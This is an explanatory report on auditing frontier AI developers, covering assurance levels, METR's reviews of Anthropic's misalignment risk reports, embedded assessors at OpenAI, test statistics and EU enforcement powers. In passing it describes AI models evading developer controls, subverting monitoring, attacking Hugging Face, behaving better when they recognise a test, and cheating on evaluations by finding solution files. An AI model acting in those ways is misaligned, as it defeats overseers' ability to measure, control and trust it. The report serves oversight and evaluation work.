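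A developer can also commission a lighter compliance review. Homewood and colleagues describe such reviews, which cover only adherence, and set out six design questions: who conducts the review, what information they use, how they assess compliance, what the public learns, how the findings affect development and release, and when the review takes place. For each question, they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option. A company can mix these, so two "third-party compliance reviews" may have little in common. For example, one reviewer might read documents once a year, while another might interview staff before every major release.

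### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a light audit from a thorough one. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's claims without checking them.

| Level | Access | Trust in the company | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mostly about a particular system | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Whether claims about that system appear sound |
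| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the organisation as well as its models | Relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks overall |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes | Takes still less for granted | The same as at AAL-2, with more confidence |
| AAL-4 | Enough to expose serious deception | Does not assume honesty on any point that matters | That the company has not materially deceived the auditor |

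They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. At the time, most outside assessors used only public information and products, and those with more access still depended on the developer's cooperation. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, for example, OpenAI filled in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. However, METR might not have found out if OpenAI had answered falsely.

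Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they call for research and early pilots. To check the monitoring promise, for example, an auditor who does not assume that the company is honest has to establish that the logs are complete and unedited, and that no model ran on machines missing from the inventory. The company's own staff keep all of those records, so the auditor would need evidence that the company cannot alter, perhaps from the chips themselves or from an outside cloud supplier, and enough experts to interpret it.

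### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* addresses misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Anthropic holds that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

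In October, METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided an outside assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording after its feedback but none of their conclusions.

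The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If a later model is capable enough to evade its developer's controls, that main reason will no longer apply, and the company will have to rely on the parts of the argument that the reviewers found weaker.

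Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and after seeing them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving reviewers private access. Even with that access, these reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but had little means of checking whether the company had described that evidence correctly.

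METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic argued in that section that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field, based partly on a survey about how the model was being used. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

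METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Such reports can appear only after a release, so a reviewer who must decide before the release cannot use them.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This matters for adherence because a company that wrongly believes it is below a threshold may not take the steps it has promised for models above it. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI R&D among the changes to Anthropic's safety framework, so anyone checking adherence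 must first establish which wording applied on which date.

METR had much greater access for this work, including a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore got a better-informed judgement than in October but were less able to check it, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

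### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise, after details emerged of how OpenAI's systems had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

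The evaluator METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up the veto it had held over the October review. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

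At OpenAI, each assessor has its own scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the most detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
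| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Company's power over the text | No veto; can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce has editorial control |
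| Other limits on publication | None announced | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results on internal-only models |

The limits in the last row could keep Apollo from publishing an important finding. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirms it. Otherwise, it can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

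Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have access to at least one internal-only model, the kind most involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but it cannot tell the public what it finds there. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes over access and redaction to that committee.

METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work could still make the models safer, but advice to a client gives outsiders less assurance than an assessment made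 for them.

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but agrees that they fall short of the promise.

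Based on the announced terms, METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than anything at OpenAI does, but the OpenAI pilots are better documented. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know the limits of what it could examine.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a developer can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports are harsh.

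Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. These ties make METR's favourable findings less persuasive to a sceptic, who cannot see the redacted evidence. They do not show that METR softened a finding, however, and its public criticism of Anthropic's evidence is some evidence that it did not.

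A more familiar conflict of interest is financial. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. METR says companies have given it model access and tokens (credits for running the models), which it also uses for research. An evaluator that takes no fee may therefore still depend on a developer for the models it needs to do its work.

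The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Under that system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

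Governments could copy only parts of this for AI. The researchers could catch a false reading by measuring the same chimney again, but a second auditor who disagrees about whether a safety framework is adequate has no comparable measurement. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, whereas one organization, METR, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon and now works inside two of them. And since the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself.

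Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors already include conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Brundage and colleagues suggest supervising auditors through a body like the PCAOB, which oversees the accounting firms that audit American public companies. The proposed body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

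The shortage of experts makes it harder to keep auditors independent. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, so some of the people proposing rules for auditors work for organisations that the rules would govern. Their experience is useful, and few others have it. Strict waiting periods would protect independence, but they would also keep out the former company researchers who know best where to look for problems. Rules about individual employees will also not be enough if a developer can buy its assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

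### Secrecy and security

Developers withhold some information because it could help attackers, and some, such as how much compute a training run used, because it could help competitors. Anthropic presents embedded evaluation as a way to address both concerns, because evaluators can see the secret evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Leaks from the auditor are the easier risk to manage, because developers can copy precautions from other industries. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise files that no outsider may read. But if the developer's own model wrote the summary, the auditor would again have to trust the developer, unless it could check some of the summary against the originals.

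METR has developed its own precautions because a leak could reveal one client's plans to another. METR (2026) sets out six levels of sensitivity for confidential information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they use codenames for it. This limits what any one person could leak, but it also leaves fewer colleagues able to challenge the team's judgement.

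These precautions don't settle how much the public should see. Anthropic's redactions in November mostly covered competitively sensitive information. The case for keeping that secret is weaker than the case for withholding instructions a terrorist could follow, although a rival that learned how to speed up its research could make the whole field harder to control. An auditor can't easily dispute a redaction in public without revealing what the company wants to hide.

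Confidentiality does not always keep important information from readers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Where companies insist on heavier redaction, a regulator with the right to read the full report could check the auditor's conclusion without revealing the evidence to competitors.

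## Testing the models themselves

Because most safety frameworks set capability thresholds, checking whether a developer has complied often comes down to reading test results.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is governments' first shared guidance on how to run such tests. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which connects government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The guidance covers tests that software scores automatically. It does not cover trials with human novices, tests of safeguards, or how to interpret the results.

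### One evaluation from scenario to decision

Suppose a developer promises to add stronger safeguards once a model matches expert biologists at working out why a laboratory procedure failed. The developer is concerned about a novice who tries to make a biological weapon and gets stuck in the laboratory.

The testers first define the ability they want to measure and write down what the test leaves out, such as obtaining materials. They then collect 400 questions and give them to biologists, whose average score of 60% becomes the threshold. An outside reviewer could already object at this stage. The Frontier Model Forum says in its report on third-party assessments that reviewers should ask whether a biology test measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

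The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They reword the instructions, give the model longer to reason and record how each change affects the score. They also need a version with reduced safeguards, because a refusal would count as a wrong answer and understate the model's ability. NAAIMES warns against tuning these settings on the questions used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. The testers here use four, 296 and 100 questions respectively.

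Software can score multiple-choice answers directly. For written answers, testers often use a second model as a judge, and they need to compare a sample of its verdicts with those of human experts.

The model gets 57 of the final 100 questions right, three points below the threshold. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 100) ≈ 0.097

The model's true score on questions of this kind could therefore be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The developer can truthfully report a result below the threshold, but the test has not shown that the model is below it. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders rerun tests when the results are this close to a threshold. A cautious developer would act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

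If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer can check the test date, score and decision against the framework, but cannot tell from the score whether the framework itself is adequate, for example whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

### What 300 clean results prove

When developers test safeguards, they hope to see no failures at all. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get harmful help from a model and all of them fail. If the safeguard's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

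p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A test of 300 attempts without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a close approximation of this upper limit. At ten million similar requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 300 attempts are too few to show that. To rule out more than one expected failure a day at that volume, testers would need about 30 million attempts without a failure.

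The bound applies only to requests similar to those in the test, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with weapons. If only 1,000 requests a day resembled the test, the same bound would allow ten failures a day. A regulator therefore needs to know how often people make such requests as well as how often the safeguard fails.

Real test attempts are rarely independent. Testers might write 30 prompts and submit each one ten times. If the model always treats the same prompt in the same way, they have only 30 separate observations, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. In practice, answers to the same prompt agree often but not always. A standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is:

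n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here, n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5%.

The attempts also differ from real use. Testers choose prompts they can think of, often short and in English, while real users write in many languages and hold long conversations. Someone intent on harm also keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also counts only the failures that someone noticed. If the judge model misses half of them, 300 attempts with no detected failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.

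### The government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced the first ones, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI can test models in classified facilities and examine them again after release.

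This access is better than most private assessors get, but the public learns little from it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

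Another American scheme covers hacking. President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. That is a little over 20 working days, about as long as the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, but the order sets no minimum. It also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

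Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes assessments by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. These assessments would require extra time and staff.

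The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, develops the open testing software Inspect and coordinates the international network NAAIMES, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed its name as it refocused on the science of evaluation. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network does not certify models. After meeting in Seoul in 2026, members planned to develop further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

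### Joint tests of the same models

The network's joint exercises provide some of the best evidence on whether governments would reach the same result for the same model. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the pilot. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers an exercise on safeguards in different languages. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* and a fuller report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), cover agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

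| Exercise | Models | Languages | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Fourteen in one test | Public tests of school maths, reading comprehension and multilingual ability | Laboratories' scores differed by up to 9.4 points on reading; the model did best in English |
| Safeguards, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Ten | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | Other languages mostly lagged slightly behind English; protection against jailbreaking was weakest |
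| Agents: data leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models, with two others as judges | Nine | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools | About 40% of English tasks passed; the best language reached 57% for one model and 35% for the other |
| Agents: cybersecurity | Two unnamed open-source models | Not a variable | Two public benchmarks, ten attempts per task | Models responded differently to the same change in settings |

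In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean teams gave Llama the same school maths test, GSM8K. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and told the model to reason step by step. Singapore initially got a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The British and American margins of error were about half a percentage point, so chance could not plausibly explain Singapore's lower score.

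The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limits on how much the model could write and to the software that extracted its final answers. After they corrected these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%. A margin of error accounts for the limited number of questions or attempts, but not for a laboratory's mistakes.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the UK scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7, and debugging could not resolve the differences. The American team had spent more time on its prompt, gave stricter instructions and let the model reason step by step. Singapore showed the model four examples, while the other two showed none. None of the scores is wrong, because the teams had made different efforts to draw out the model's ability. But if a law set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed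 it only in the American test.

The United States is not listed among the participants in the later exercises. In the safeguards exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and native speakers in the participating countries checked the answers. The rate of acceptable answers in other languages stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English rate. Most languages had only one run. The violent-crime category had 100 prompts, so even a perfect score in one language could not have ruled out a failure rate of up to about 3%, assuming the prompts were independent and representative.

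Scoring was difficult too. In Cantonese and Malay, for example, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. A judge model that gives too much weight to the warning will count the answer as safe. In the agent exercise, the two judge models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages they were more lenient than the reviewers. A developer that relied on these judges alone would have tended to overstate its agents' safety.

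### Threats to a valid result

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the most dangerous error when a threshold triggers safeguards. UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office varied the agents' settings in the cybersecurity tests. One model did worse as the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other barely changed. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI cautions that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit.

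The test environment can also hide a model's ability. The two models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the reported success rates may be too low. An assessor who sees only the final success rate cannot tell failures caused by these faults from failures caused by a lack of skill.

Leaked test questions distort results in different directions depending on the test. Training on the answers to a biology exam makes a model look more capable than it is, which could trigger safeguards too early, while training to refuse the exact prompts in a safeguard test makes it look safer than it is. Models can also inflate their scores during a test by searching for answers online or finding a solution file left on the machine. NAAIMES recommends cutting off internet access unless the task needs it and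 automatically scanning the transcripts for cheating.

Keeping test questions private reduces leaks. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outsiders can't check the quality of private questions. Canada's AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should publish their purpose and methods while withholding dangerous or easily contaminated material.

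During evaluations, some models produce text stating that they are being tested. This makes the results less reliable because a model might behave better under test than in ordinary use. Testers can search transcripts for such remarks and report how often they occur. Suppose these remarks appear in 60 of the 300 clean attempts. Excluding those leaves 240 attempts and raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.25%.

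That correction is probably too small, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. NAAIMES says that measuring such unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. The agent exercise's organisers recommend more realistic tasks and tools, which may help, but no one can confirm from a transcript alone that a model believed the scenario was real. A regulator should therefore give less weight to good behaviour in a test than to a demonstrated ability, since a model that completes a hard task without cheating has shown that it can do it.

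Developers may update a model after testing it, and even an unchanged model can perform differently depending on who runs it. For example, a cloud provider might store the model's weights at lower precision to save money. NAAIMES wants testers to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. A regulator needs these records to establish whether a company sold the model that the laboratory tested, and can use them to rerun the test on the current version and see what has changed.

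### What a regulator can establish

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, and a single well-documented success may be enough to refute a developer's claim that the model lacks it. Failure to find the ability is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the testers' skill, the number of attempts and the time they had. A regulator can also establish that a promised test took place, or that one version did better than another under the same conditions. The European Commission has the power to demand access to a model, which lets its own testers try settings that the developer did not.

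The regulator and the developer could make results harder to dispute by agreeing on the method before anyone sees a score. NAAIMES considers such preregistration best practice. For the fictional biology test, they would agree on the 100 sealed questions, the effort to spend on elicitation and what the developer must do if the margin of error includes the threshold. Without the last rule, the developer could call a score of 57% a pass while the regulator called it a warning.

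A regulator needs evidence from outside the model, such as records of misuse and trials with human novices, because a model's high score in biology does not measure how many people want to make a weapon, whether they could get the materials or how often the company's other safeguards would stop them.

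## How the European Union investigates and sanctions

The European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents, open the model to testers and change how it manages risk, and can fine a developer that refuses. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties began to apply. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that having a single enforcer avoids the fragmentation that has slowed enforcement of EU data-protection law, which 27 national systems enforce.

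### What can start a case

Suppose a developer states in its Model Report that a new model falls below the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A month after release, a security firm gets the model to break into a copy of a hospital's network without human help. The AI Office might learn of this from the news, from one of the developer's business customers or employees, or from the Office's own scientific advisers.

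A company that builds AI systems on another developer's model (a "downstream provider" in the Act) can file a complaint against that developer. The AI Office opened a channel for these complaints in August, along with a secure tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them. A hospital attacked by the model would have no such right unless it had also built a product on the model.

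The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to support the alert, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The AI Office must act on the alert or close it within two weeks of receiving all the information it asked for.

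Panel members can also ask the Commission to request documents from a developer if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the member leading the task and the contributors assigned to it, normally two, may read what the developer sends. Thirty-one experts might therefore have to vote on an alert when only three of them have seen the most important evidence.

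### Dialogue and information requests

The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice". The Office held such talks throughout the year before it could enforce anything, and expected to intensify them afterwards. In the hospital case, the developer might explain that the security firm had used a tool its own testers never tried. These talks can fix a problem quickly, but they are private, so outsiders can't tell whether the Office pressed hard or accepted a weak answer.

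If doubts remain, the Commission can use Article 91 to request technical documentation, Model Reports and other records. Here it would want every run of the hacking tests, because a Model Report needs to contain only five random samples from each evaluation. If the developer does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, after which the developer risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can also fine the developer for a false or incomplete answer.

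### Testing the model by order

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the AI Office's power to evaluate a model. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test for compliance only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. But it can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, so it can check whether a model is safe even when the developer has met every commitment in its framework.

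The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did. The Commission must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it
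- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the work. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters because a test of safeguards may need many thousands of attempts. If testers in the hospital case had the weights, they could try to remove the model's safeguards themselves instead of relying on a version the developer had prepared. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is the nearest private equivalent, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

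The Commission may require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model on them, or learn what the investigators suspect. Without logs, however, the developer may find it harder to dispute a result or notice if a tester misuses the model. Under the regulation, the Commission decides how much logging has to stop in each case.

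The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, choosing them from the scientific panel, through an open call or through a public contract. To judge their independence, it considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It also considers their earlier work for the Commission. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not qualify.

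These rules shrink an already small pool of experts, because METR and Apollo Research now work inside companies that the Commission might investigate. The regulation does not automatically exclude people with recent contracts, so the Commission can decide that a particular contract is harmless.

None of the powers the Commission lists would let it search a developer's offices or seize its computers. The Commission relies on the developer to provide the right version of the model and complete records, and can fine a developer that doesn't. It also cannot request access to an internal model that it does not know exists.

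### Required measures and binding commitments

Suppose the Commission's testers confirm that the model can break into the hospital network. Under Article 93, as Christoph describes it, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards or, in the most extreme case, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Recall works poorly for an open-weight model because the developer cannot delete copies that others have downloaded.

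Before requiring anything, the AI Office may hold another structured dialogue. If the developer offers to fix the problem, for example by giving the model's hacking abilities only to vetted security firms, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. A binding commitment can reduce the risk much sooner than a fine, as long as it is precise enough to check. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment, the measures don't work, the Commission relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

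The Commission can also order interim measures before it formally opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act makes the matter urgent. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the available evidence points to a breach. The regulation sets no maximum duration for such an order, so a developer could lose months of sales before the Commission finishes its case. The power is of limited use against a model that a company runs only internally, because the Commission must first find an apparent breach of the Act.

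### From preliminary findings to a fine

The Commission opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. It must then send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The developer can request an extension before the deadline, but the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late.

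Once it has the findings, the developer can ask to see the file behind them. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence unredacted, but they may not share it with the developer. This matters for AI because the Commission might judge one developer's security partly by comparing it with a rival's, and the rival would not want a competitor to learn about its defences. Access does not extend to the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

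The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, or after the breach ends if it was continuous. A request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a breach ended on 1 July 2026 and the Commission requested information about it on 1 October, the deadline would move from July 2031 to October 2031. Further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest, plus any time the case spent before the Court of Justice. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has five more years to collect it.

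### How large the fine can be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently in any of four ways: breaking the rules, mishandling an information request, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a required measure. The same ceiling applies to all four:

Maximum fine = 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million, whichever is higher

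The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover. A small start-up could in theory face a fine larger than its annual revenue, but the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

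Article 101 sets no lower ceiling on fines for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. With a 1% ceiling, a company with a turnover of €20 billion might choose to hide its test logs, because it would risk a fine of €200 million for hiding them and €600 million if they proved a serious breach. Under Article 101, the maximum is €600 million in both cases.

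To set a fine within the ceiling, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What signing the Code changes

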